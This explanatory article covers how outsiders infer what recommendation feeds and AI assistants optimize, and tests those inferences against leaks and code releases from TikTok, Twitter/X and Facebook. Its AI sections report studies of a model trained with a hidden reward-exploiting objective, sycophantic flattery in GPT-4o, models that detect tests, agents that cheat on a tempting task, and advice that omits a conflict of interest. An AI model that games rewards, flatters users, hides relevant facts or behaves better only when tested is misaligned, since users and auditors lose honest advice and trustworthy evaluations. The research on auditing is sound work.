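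In 2024 Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the two approaches on YouTube with "counterfactual bots". As Efstratiou and colleagues describe the design, one bot behaves like a real user while its twin follows YouTube's recommendations at random. If the twin ends up with more partisan videos, the recommendations are adding partisan videos beyond the user's own choices. If it ends up with fewer, the user was seeking out partisan videos more than YouTube was recommending them. Neither result shows why YouTube recommends those videos.

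An audit's findings can also become outdated. In early 2025, Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months repeating earlier TikTok audits, including the one by Vombatkere and colleagues. Following a creator had affected the feed most in the earlier studies, but watching videos had the largest effect in the new one. The results also depended on how the researchers measured similarity. Feeds from accounts in different countries looked almost unrelated under a strict measure, but about 65 percent similar under a looser one, compared with 80 to 90 percent for accounts within the United States.

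TikTok may have changed its algorithm between the audits, but the website's failure to record follows could explain the new ranking just as well. The available videos had also changed, and Mosnar and colleagues could not separate the effect of this from a change in the algorithm because the earlier teams had not published the recommendations their accounts received. Mosnar and colleagues released their own data and code so that later teams can try to separate the two.

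## What can be inferred about AI assistants and agents?

An auditor studying an AI assistant can write the full set of options it chooses from, including the price of each product. She can't do this with a feed such as TikTok's, which never shows her the videos it didn't select. She can also ask the assistant the same question in a thousand new conversations and count how often the answer changes, which a feed doesn't allow either.

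Some features of AI assistants make it harder to infer what they optimize. An assistant can reply with any text, so an investigator has to restrict it to a fixed set of answers or find a reliable way to classify its replies. The company that deploys the model usually adds a system prompt, standing instructions that users don't see, so one model may serve different interests in two apps. The newest models also often identify their situation as a possible test.

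### Choice experiments on shopping agents

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (all since replaced by newer models) shop in a mock online store. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, and the model had to pick one for a typical person with no particular requirements. The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. On every page, they randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and review counts, and attached tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" to random products.

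Random placement removes the main difficulty in studying real product rankings, and the auditor knows every feature the agent could see. Allouah and colleagues then fitted the kind of logit model that Reimers and Waldfogel used for human shoppers, scoring each product as

U = b₁ ln(price) + b₂ × rating + b₃ ln(reviews) + (weights for position and tags) + (the product's fixed appeal).

The weights are easier to compare once the auditor converts them into money. For Claude Sonnet 4, the Overall Pick tag adds 1.060 to U, while multiplying the price by k subtracts 1.623 × ln(k). The two cancel when k = exp(1.060/1.623) = 1.92, so the tag offsets a 92 percent price increase. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

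| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |

The "Sponsored" tag made all three models less likely to select a product. A product with a 10 percent chance of selection without the tag had an 8.9 percent chance with it for Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0 percent for GPT-4.1 and 7.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So none of the three favored advertisers, at least in a shop where doing so would not have benefited the models or their developers.

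The weights on position are harder to interpret as an objective. Probably no one at these companies wanted an agent to favor products in the top row. GPT-4.1 also favored the leftmost column and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and position still mattered when the researchers supplied a plain text list or told the agents to ignore position. These weights probably come from how the models process lists. The agents also made clear mistakes. When one product had a rating 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical rivals, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 15 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 nearly 29 percent. Randomization shows that a feature changes the agent's choices, but the auditor needs other evidence to decide whether the agent values the feature or handles it badly.

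The weights also depend on the prompt and the model version. Telling the agents to prioritize price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the Overall Pick tag. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row. The wording of a product's description also affects purchases, although the formula includes it in each product's fixed appeal. When a second AI rewrote one product's description, that product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent.

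### Sponsorship and conflicts of interest

A shopping agent that distrusts a visible "Sponsored" tag might still promote sponsored products if its operator told it to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations, using twelve models. A user request of about 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) removed the sponsorship effect in every model. The paper treats harmful sponsored products as an exception, because teaching users what to ask would not solve that problem. An auditor therefore can't report a single weight that a model gives to sponsorship. She has to say what the user asked for, and probably has to test both a careless request and a careful one.

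An investigator can look for the operator's influence by asking the same questions in the company's app and through its API, where the investigator writes the system prompt. If the answers differ consistently, something in the app is responsible, but it could just as easily be a different model version or the app's search tool as a commercial instruction.

According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ChatGPT could show ads below its responses to eligible users of its Free and Go plans as of May 2026, and the main assistants that carried advertising kept it in clearly labeled units. The paper found no public documentation of a live system that auctions ad space inside the generated text. Companies could still influence that text in undocumented ways, which is a reason to test for such influence but not to presume it.

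An assistant may also favor its maker. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems downplay their own creators' controversies more than they downplay other companies'. The comparison is needed because a model that downplays every company's controversies equally is cautious, not loyal. Even a clear difference would not show whether the company trained the model to protect it or the model picked up the company's view from its training text.

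In a business setting, an executive's interests may conflict with the firm's. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) gave models decisions in which one option would benefit an executive personally. In one trial, the chief executive's bonus depended on an operating income of $9.8 million, and the forecast was $30,000 short. The model's written reasoning mentioned the bonus and added that it should not be the main driver of the decision, but its recommendation omitted the bonus. The paper warns that this one example does not show intentional concealment. To learn whether the bonus affected the advice, an auditor would have to vary who benefits while keeping the business case the same, and the study includes such a comparison. Without one, the auditor could mistake ordinary caution about spending for loyalty to the executive.

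### Weighing honesty against kindness

A common worry about AI assistants is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they would like to hear. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured a related trade-off using a model that psychologists developed to explain polite speech in people.

In a typical question, someone has baked a cake, and the speaker privately gives it between one and five stars. The language model has to choose what the speaker would say from eight options, consisting of four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing". The psychologists' model scores each option u as

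U(u) = ω_inf × (information) + ω_soc × (kindness) + ω_pre × (self-presentation),

and the chance of choosing it is proportional to exp(αU). Information is the logarithm of the probability that a listener who hears u will assign to the speaker's true opinion. Kindness is the number of stars the listener will think the cake got. Self-presentation measures how well the remark makes the speaker appear to strike a particular balance, φ, between honesty and kindness, where 1 is all honesty and 0 is all kindness.

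Suppose a speaker is describing a one-star cake and self-presentation plays no role. "Terrible" would make the listener 90 percent sure that the cake deserves one star, and the listener would expect 1.1 stars on average. "Not amazing" would make the listener 30 percent sure and expect 2.2 stars. "Terrible" scores higher on information by ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.1, and "not amazing" scores higher on kindness by 1.1 stars. Because the two differences are equal, a speaker who usually says "not amazing" gives kindness more weight than information. Answers about better and worse cakes narrow down the weights further.

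Murthy and colleagues estimated the weights for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from their answers alone. Versions that reasoned before answering projected more honesty than versions that did not, with φ about 0.2 higher. Instructions strongly affected the weights. When the models were told to make someone feel good, their answers put high weight on seeming kind but little on information or actual kindness, a pattern the researchers had proposed as a signature of sycophancy. The weights shifted much less for people given similar goals in the original psychology study.

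The researchers also partly checked whether the weights reflect training. They trained two open models on two sets of feedback, one emphasizing harmlessness and the other truthfulness and following instructions. As expected, the first set generally produced more weight on kindness and the second more weight on information. But the choice of starting model seemed to affect the weights more than the feedback did. Some of what an auditor measures in a finished assistant may therefore come from earlier training rather than from what the company aimed for when it tuned the assistant.

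The fit is modest evidence. On answers held back from the fitting, the estimated weights had half the average squared error of randomly picked weights, which are a weak baseline. The three goals come from research on people, and Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that other goals may describe language models better. The weights were also estimated from multiple-choice questions about cakes, and may not apply to something as different as a two-hour conversation about someone's marriage.

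### Finding an objective that someone planted

The best test of an auditing method is a system whose objective someone else knows. Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, created such a system for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a language model about supposed flaws in the reward models used in RLHF, then trained it to exploit some of them. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it did not belong. The model came to do whatever its training text described as earning high scores from reward models, including things it had never been trained to do.

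Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what its objective was.

| Teams | Access | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Model weights and training data | Yes, all three |
| One | Black-box access only | No |

This task was harder than applying inverse reinforcement learning to models trained against toxicity, where the analysts knew what they were looking for. The successful teams searched the training data, probed the model's behavior and examined its internal representations. Access to the data was a large advantage because it contained the documents about reward models. An outside auditor of a commercial assistant is in the position of the fourth team, which lacked that access.

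One failure by one team doesn't prove that black-box access is insufficient. The team may have been unlucky, and no team had the weights without the training data, so the experiment can't show which kind of access mattered more. Still, odd recipes alone would reveal little about the objective. An auditor who noticed the chocolate in them could attribute it to a preference for desserts, and would have to connect it with many other quirks before she suspected that the model was optimizing for its graders' approval.

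### ChatGPT's flattering update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model had become fawning, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts. In effect, they had inferred from its behavior that it was optimizing for the user's approval. OpenAI agreed that the behavior was real and began withdrawing the update on April 28.

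OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, explained that during training the company scores a model's answers with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape how the finished model behaves. The April update had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

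OpenAI's disclosure supports what users had concluded about the assistant's behavior. It also gives a cause that users could not have identified from the behavior alone, because a system prompt that demanded warmth could also have made the assistant flatter people. OpenAI reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt before it finished withdrawing the update. The company added that the assistant's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

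The launch metric agreed with the new reward signal, since the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. OpenAI's published rules for model behavior already discouraged sycophancy, so it would have been going too far to infer from the flattery that the company wanted a flattering model.

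This check is weaker than one against code or internal data because it relies on the company's own account of its mistake. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as something it already used in training. In the later post, however, it called the signal an addition. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who took this to be the first use of such an additional reward. Outsiders still can't tell how much of the signal was new or how much weight it had.

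### Models that suspect a test

All of these methods depend on an assistant behaving in tests much as it does in ordinary use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives reasons to doubt this. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports the institute's finding that in 96 percent of cases in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, describes Chinese models that went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

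Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehavior. If the tests are a fair sample of ordinary use, she can be 95 percent confident that the model misbehaves in less than 0.3 percent of such cases. But suppose the model considered in 960 of the tests that it might be in a test. Unless she assumes this made no difference to its behavior, she can count only the other 40, and her upper limit rises to about 7 percent. Even that may be too low, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and the 40 cases may differ from the rest in other ways.

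A model can suspect that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 tried to measure whether the model acted on such suspicions. In 43 percent of transcripts, a review of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

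Experiments on other models have produced conflicting results about the direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The same line reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. These are tentative results from a single environment.

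Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite gap. All six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This may partly explain why the two studies differ, because peralice's extra line also told the model what the benchmark measured.

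An auditor therefore can't correct for test awareness by discounting every good result. She can instead add a hint of a test to randomly chosen prompts, as one more attribute in a choice experiment, and measure the effect. A large effect is more informative than a small one, because a model that already treats nearly every prompt as a likely test may respond little to the hint. Measuring the gap between tests and real use directly, as Hsu and Arnesen did, requires records of real use, which an outsider could get only from the company or from users who donate their conversations.

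Bad behavior in a test remains useful evidence, even if the model wrote that nothing was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends counting it, because it found that models often gave invalid reasons for believing that their targets were simulated. Good behavior is more ambiguous. A model that aims to give honest advice and one that aims to do so only when someone may be checking would give the same answers in every test they recognize, so more tests of that kind can't distinguish them. The same doubt applies to the shopping experiments, since a newer agent that recognized a mock shop might avoid sponsored products there and still buy them in a real one.

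## Did outside inferences about TikTok and X match later disclosures?

Outsiders can rarely check their inferences about a commercial feed, but TikTok and X are partial exceptions. An employee leaked a description of TikTok's ranking in 2021, and X has published parts of its code several times since 2023. A disclosure may confirm an earlier inference, refute it, or have no bearing on it.

### The Wall Street Journal's bots

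In *How TikTok’s Algorithm Figures Out Your Deepest Desires* (2021), Barry, Cart and colleagues gave each of the Wall Street Journal's TikTok test accounts its own date of birth, IP address and interests, such as yoga or extreme sports. The accounts did not declare these interests. Instead, they paused on or re-watched videos with matching hashtags or images, according to 5Rights Foundation's *TikTok’s Secretive Algorithm Unpacked by The Wall Street Journal*. *What Makes TikTok Tick* reports that TikTok homed in on most of the interests in less than two hours.

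At the time, TikTok said that what people watch, share, like and follow shaped the feed. The reporters concluded that how long people linger on a video matters by far the most, and that TikTok can work out what someone wants from that alone.

The experiment is better evidence that lingering is enough to shape a feed than that lingering matters most. If the accounts showed interest only by lingering, the reporters could not compare lingering with liking. That comparison would have required other accounts that liked videos without watching them for long. Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok’s seemingly all-knowing algorithm* reports TikTok's objection that real people have more varied interests than the bots. That is a good reason to doubt that a real person's feed would narrow as much, but not that the feed responds to lingering.

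A feed can also respond to watch time without maximizing it. Suppose a feed maximizes only likes but uses watch time to predict them. Its model has learned that people who linger on yoga videos like 8 percent of the yoga videos they see, while other people like 2 percent. An account that lingers on yoga but never likes anything will soon get a feed full of yoga, just as the Journal's accounts did.

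### "TikTok Algo 101"

In December 2021, Ben Smith of the New York Times reported on an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101". TikTok's engineers in Beijing had written it to explain the algorithm to non-technical staff, and the company confirmed that it was genuine. Gizmodo reproduces the formula it contained:

P_like × V_like + P_comment × V_comment + E_playtime × V_playtime + P_play × V_play

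Each P is the predicted probability of an action, E_playtime is the expected viewing time, and each V is the value TikTok puts on that outcome. The feed shows the videos with the highest scores. The engineers called the equation "highly simplified" but wrote that the real one followed the same logic.

According to the document, the formula's "ultimate goal" was to add daily active users. Smith reported that TikTok had chosen to optimize two related metrics, retention (whether people come back) and time spent. *Tiktok algorithm explained leak how it works* (2021) lists four broader aims: value to the user, long-term value to the user, value to creators and value to the platform. The engineers worried that people who saw too much of one subject would get bored and leave. They proposed a daily limit on videos with the same tag, and the app might insert a "forced recommendation" to show someone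 something new.

The leak confirms that watch time was part of TikTok's objective, since play time has its own term in the formula and time spent was a stated goal. It also shows that watch time was not the whole objective. It doesn't show whether watch time mattered most, because the published formula omits the numerical values that weight each term.

Two invented videos show how much depends on those numbers. A recipe video has an expected viewing time of 40 seconds and a 2 percent chance of a like. A joke video has an expected viewing time of 15 seconds and a 12 percent chance of a like. In this example, each second counts as one point and the other terms are ignored.

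| Value of a like | Recipe's score | Joke's score | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 42 | 27 | Recipe |
| 400 points | 48 | 63 | Joke |

The order flips when a like is worth 250 seconds of viewing. "TikTok Algo 101" could accurately describe both a company that values a like at 100 seconds and one that values it at 400, but their feeds would differ noticeably.

The bots could not have revealed some of the rest. A bot doesn't delete the app when it is bored, so its feed can't show whether TikTok gives up viewing time today to keep a user for next month. The feed also can't show whether TikTok recommended a video because the viewer would like it or because TikTok wanted to encourage its creator.

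The simplified formula has no term for following an account, but the TikTok audits that Mosnar and colleagues repeated had found that following affected the feed more than anything else. Both can be true, because following an account can raise the predicted viewing time and the predicted chance of a like for that creator's videos. Audits with test accounts measure which actions change these predictions, while the formula's values determine how much each prediction counts.

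The formula was not entirely secret when the Journal published its investigation in July 2021. Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times* quotes a report by Zeyi Yang of Protocol that a document with the same formula, word for word, had appeared on Chinese platforms that January. The document did not name the app, but it had plenty of hints that it described Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister. An auditor who knew of the document would have had a candidate objective to test that was precise, at least in form.

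An expert might have guessed the form without the leak. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the leaked document for the Times, called the recommendation engine it described "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff", according to FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021). He also said the document gave little detail about how TikTok makes its predictions.

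### Did Twitter boost Elon Musk's posts?

The best-known claim about Twitter's ranking under Elon Musk came from insiders, not from an audit. In February 2023, Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* reported, based on interviews and internal documents, that Musk had ordered changes after his tweet about the Super Bowl did worse than President Biden's. A passage from the article, quoted by the blog Balloon Juice, describes code that multiplied the scores of Musk's tweets by 1,000 and exempted him from the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed. Futurism reported that the multiplier was later lowered but still in effect.

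Musk called the article "bogus" and said Twitter would sue the employee he believed had planted it (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a ‘disgruntled employee’*).

Outside data fit the report but do not prove it. In the feeds from February 2023 that Efstratiou and colleagues analyzed, Musk's posts reached nearly twice as many participants under Twitter's ranking as in chronological order. A boost could explain the difference, but so could an engagement ranking if people reacted strongly to the company's new owner. Even so, his posts reached slightly under half of the participants. A multiplier of 1,000 would probably have put him in more feeds than that whenever he had posted recently, so these figures fit a smaller boost, or none, better than the original one. Gravino, Sardo and Brugnoli (2024) compared Musk's account with Biden's in *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic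 adjustments on public discourse*, but they assumed the change had happened and studied its effects on public discourse.

When Twitter published its code on March 31, 2023, readers quickly found a label called "author_is_elon". *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) explains that the label belonged to a set of metrics about Musk's tweets, which Twitter fed into its platform for running experiments. Similar metrics covered prominent Democrats and Republicans. Twitter soon deleted this code from the public version.

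Messing points out that a company with a special boost for Musk would want exactly these measurements, but so would one whose engineers were merely afraid of annoying him. The label therefore doesn't confirm the multiplier, but it is rare evidence of what Twitter measured when it tested changes. If Musk's reach influenced which changes Twitter kept, it was part of the launch metric even if the ranking formula had no term for him.

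### The weights Twitter published

Alongside the code, Twitter published the weights it gave to each predicted action. Four of them show the pattern.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| The user replies, and the author engages with the reply | 75 |
| The user replies | 13.5 |
| The user retweets | 1.0 |
| The user likes | 0.5 |

A reply counted as much as 27 likes or 13.5 retweets. A 1 percent chance of a reply therefore added as much to a tweet's score as a 27 percent chance of a like. Messing's article and some later news reports equate a reply with 27 retweets, which does not fit the weights.

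Narayanan explains in his analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Twitter stored these numbers separately from the code because it changed them often, and that it had already updated the published file once by the time he wrote. People who looked for weights in the code found the wrong ones. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, on Michael Tsai's blog, quotes a list with boosts of 30 for a like, 20 for a retweet and 1 for a reply, nearly the reverse of the published order. Those numbers probably came from the search code, which Messing says others had mistaken for the ranking formula.

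The published weights confirm researchers' assumption that Twitter ranked tweets by predicted engagement. They also fit Epstein and colleagues' tentative finding that X's ranking favored replies over likes in 2024. But X may have changed the weights by then, so the agreement is only suggestive.

Even published numbers can be hard to interpret. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. Narayanan warns against reading this as two to four times the reach, because reach also depends on which tweets compete for each place and how users react.

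### Checking the code against real feeds

Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi began the study reported in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023) before Twitter released its code. A browser extension recorded the timelines of volunteers, most of them recruited through French media. The researchers compared these timelines with all the posts from a large sample of the accounts the volunteers followed. The main analysis covered 463 people.

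The researchers then used the release to predict that tweets from a user's own community would appear more often than their share of the posts, because Twitter's engineers had written that detecting communities of accounts was important to the recommendations. To test this, they divided a map of who follows whom into 352 communities. Only 4.1 percent of the accounts that participants followed belonged to the participant's own community, but tweets from those accounts appeared twice as often as their share of the posts would predict. With larger, looser communities, the increase was only 41 percent.

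The published weights also help explain an earlier result. Between mid-January and early February 2023, toxic tweets' share of participants' timelines was 49 percent higher than their share of tweets posted by the accounts they followed. Across Twitter, toxic tweets drew more than twice as many likes and replies per view as other tweets, and only 10 to 20 percent fewer retweets and quotes.

Suppose an ordinary tweet has a 0.2 percent chance of a reply, a 2 percent chance of a like and a 0.3 percent chance of a retweet. The published weights give it a score of 0.040. A toxic tweet with twice the chance of a reply or a like, and a 15 percent lower chance of a retweet, would score 0.077. A formula that does not directly reward toxicity could therefore still strongly favor toxic tweets. The full formula also penalized tweets that users were likely to reject, which may have offset some of this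 advantage.

Other results were less consistent with the released code. Among the accounts people followed, those with fewer than 576 followers got almost twice their proportional share of the timeline, while those with more than 110,000 got about 10 percent less than theirs. The code might suggest the opposite, since it included a reputation score based partly on follower counts. Bouchaud and colleagues suggest that Twitter was trying to keep feeds diverse.

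Reply rates are more puzzling, because the formula gives replies a weight of 13.5, which seems to predict that tweets with high reply rates would be amplified. Amplification did rise with a tweet's reply rate at first, but tweets with rates above 1.67 percent appeared 97 percent less often than their share of posts would predict. Bouchaud and colleagues attribute the drop to Twitter's preference for recent posts. Low exposure may also have caused the high reply rates. A reply rate is replies divided by views, so a tweet that Twitter showed to hardly anyone can have a high rate after just a few replies. Twitter's formula also used a prediction for each user, not an average calculated weeks later.

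A direct test would run Twitter's trained models on real tweets and compare the output with real feeds. Twitter withheld the models, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (*Auditing the audits*, 2024) trained substitutes on 16.7 million tweet views recorded from volunteers. They then simulated feeds for 6,363 French accounts, ranking tweets by the probability of a like plus the probability of a retweet.

Across all users together, the simulated ranking could seem to favor the mainstream right over the mainstream left, an imbalance Twitter's own researchers had found on the real platform. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti separated users by their politics, the ranking favored posts that matched each user's own leaning. Engagement ranking alone can therefore produce such an imbalance, but the simulation doesn't show that it did so on Twitter. The simulation also left out replies, which the published formula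 weighted far more heavily than likes or retweets.

### Later releases from X

X updated its published code in September 2025. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced each decision in the finished timeline back through about 615,000 lines of code to what produced it. They found 13 places where the running system depends on something X did not publish, including the ranking model and the values of 30 ranking weights. All 30 weights default to zero in the code, and X sets the real values elsewhere. With the default values, the published formula gives every post a score of zero, so it is compatible with any feed.

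A reader of the code can also misjudge what X has stopped doing. The 2025 version no longer runs the explicit boosts for paying subscribers, but X still gives the ranking model each author's subscriber status, and the model may have learned to raise or lower scores because of it. Bekavac and Mayer also found leftover files from 2023 that no part of the current feed uses. They refer to 36 settings that the 2025 release no longer defines, including 17 old engagement weights. Someone who did not check which code runs could mistake an abandoned ranking formula for the current one.

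Audits have found that X amplifies right-leaning posts. In the 2025 code, Grok, the company's language model, can label a post as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score adjustment or model input that depends on it. This is evidence against a simple rule that promotes right-leaning posts, but the ranking model could still have learned to favor them from other information about the posts and their authors.

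In January 2026, X published a separate, rewritten system in which a model based on Grok makes the predictions. The notes published with the code (X, 2026) list 15 predicted actions, from likes and replies to blocking the author. The score is still a weighted sum of the predictions, in which actions such as likes and shares raise a post's score and actions such as blocks and reports lower it, according to the notes. The notes don't give the weights, so they don't show whether a reply is still worth 27 likes. The list now includes a prediction of whether a user will pause on a post. In 2023, Narayanan had welcomed the absence of such predictions, because optimizing for pauses tends to favor trashy content that people can't help looking at.

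PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported that the January release also lacked training data, a trained model and the advertising code that Musk had promised. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun of Cornell University called the code "redacted" and said it gave a false impression that outsiders could use it for oversight. X told users it had left out the weights for security reasons. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social media platforms, said researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs.

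X addressed part of this criticism on May 15, 2026, when it added a small trained model of about 3 gigabytes and code that places advertisements. The notes still gave no weights for actions such as replies and likes, so researchers who simulate X have had to use the ones from 2023. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) uses the 2023 weights for replies, retweets and likes, and assigns quotes a weight of 2.0 because Twitter never published one.

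### Why code leaves the objective open

Without the weights, a reader of the code knows which outcomes X may reward but not how much each counts relative to the others. An auditor could use the small model's predictions and the order of posts in her own feed to bound the weights, as in the simplest case of inverse reinforcement learning, but only if those predictions are close to those of the model X uses.

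The training data matter as much as the weights. Two platforms could run identical code that rewards replies and still promote different posts. If people on one platform mostly reply to argue, its model learns to predict replies to provocative posts, while the same code promotes good news on a platform where people mostly reply to thank or congratulate each other. Narayanan argues that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will usually behave more alike than two models trained on different data with the same algorithm.

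Missing code is also weak evidence that a platform does not do something. In October 2024, according to PPC Land (2026), Jesse Colombo found that posts with outside links got 94 percent fewer views than identical posts without them. The 2026 notes describe no penalty for links. But PPC Land reports that the new model does not predict clicks on outside links, so a post gets no direct credit for them. The model may also have learned that people who follow a link stop liking and replying. Either could lower the ranking of posts with links without an explicit penalty, though Colombo tested the older system.

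Finally, the releases don't reveal X's launch metric, which may steer the weights toward something the formula doesn't list.

| Inference from outside | Main evidence | What the company disclosed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's objective includes watch time | The Journal's bots | Play time is in the formula, and time spent is a stated goal | Confirmed |
| Watch time matters more to TikTok than anything else | The Journal's bots | A formula without values | Not addressed |
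| Twitter boosted Musk's posts | Insiders' accounts, and his reach in real feeds | Code that measured his tweets separately | Consistent, but not confirmed |
| Twitter's ranking favored engagement, including on toxic tweets | Volunteers' timelines | Weights that strongly favor replies | Confirmed for engagement, plausible for toxic tweets |
| X favored replies over likes in 2024 | Users' values compared with their feeds | Weights from 2023 only | Consistent, but not confirmed |
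| X gives right-leaning posts extra weight | Amplification in audits | No such rule in the 2025 code, but no ranking model either | Not addressed |
| X demotes posts with links | One user's test | No such rule in the 2026 notes, and no weights | Not addressed |

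## What have internal documents shown about Meta, Google and Amazon?

Most of the internal evidence about Meta, Google and Amazon comes from whistleblowers, reporters and opposing lawyers. It reveals more than X's code does about what the companies wanted and what their employees argued over, but less about how their systems calculate a score.

### Facebook's points for comments and anger

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favor "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between people over passive viewing. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked thousands of pages of internal documents in 2021, and the Wall Street Journal published the point system Facebook used to score these interactions.

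| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction (such as love or angry), or a reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The Journal described the system as a measure of the feed's success. The Washington Post, working from the same leak, reported that the ranking formula also counted a reaction as five likes, so both the metric and the formula gave reactions more weight than likes.

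Suppose that out of every 1,000 people who see a wedding photo, 60 like it, four react with a heart and two write a significant comment. A political post gets 20 likes, 15 angry reactions and six significant comments. The photo scores 60 + 20 + 60 = 140 and the political post 20 + 75 + 180 = 275. Even if angry reactions earned nothing, the political post would still score higher, with 200 points. The points for comments can therefore be enough to put a post that starts an argument ahead, although the angry emoji got most of the public attention.

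Outside researchers had already inferred much of this. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analyzed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news outlets and members of Congress. With each additional word about the opposing political side, the odds that a post would be shared rose 67 percent. The study measured what users did, not how Facebook ranked posts, but its results implied that a feed ranked by engagement would spread such posts.

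People who posted for a living had better data because they could compare the reach of their posts before and after the change. The Journal reported that Jonah Peretti, then head of BuzzFeed, warned Facebook in 2018 that the new ranking was rewarding divisive material. One Polish political party told Facebook's researchers that the algorithm had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 percent.

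These outsiders were right about the effect, but the leak doesn't support the stronger claim that Facebook set out to promote anger. At first the formula gave an angry reaction the same weight as a loving one. The documents show, according to the Post, that by 2019 Facebook's data scientists had confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. Facebook cut the weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation, and their activity on Facebook did not fall. The weight had apparently added little engagement, so even a published weight can be a poor guide to what a company gains from it.

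A memo from April 2020 may be the most informative document about the launch metric. An executive had proposed removing a boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains. She told colleagues that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". An outsider could not have learned from the feed's behavior why Facebook kept the boost.

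### Did Instagram aim for teenagers' time?

In 2026 lawyers asked several juries to decide whether Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had designed its apps to keep young people on them. A 2015 email set a goal of increasing time spent by 12 percent. Another, from 2016, described Instagram's overall company goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'*.

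In a deposition shown to jurors in New Mexico, Zuckerberg said that time spent had been a major engagement goal but that Meta had focused on other metrics since about 2017, as Lee reported in *'That's not what we're trying to do'* (2026). The two emails fit that account because they predate the change. He also told investors in early 2018 that showing fewer viral videos had reduced time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, which fits his account too.

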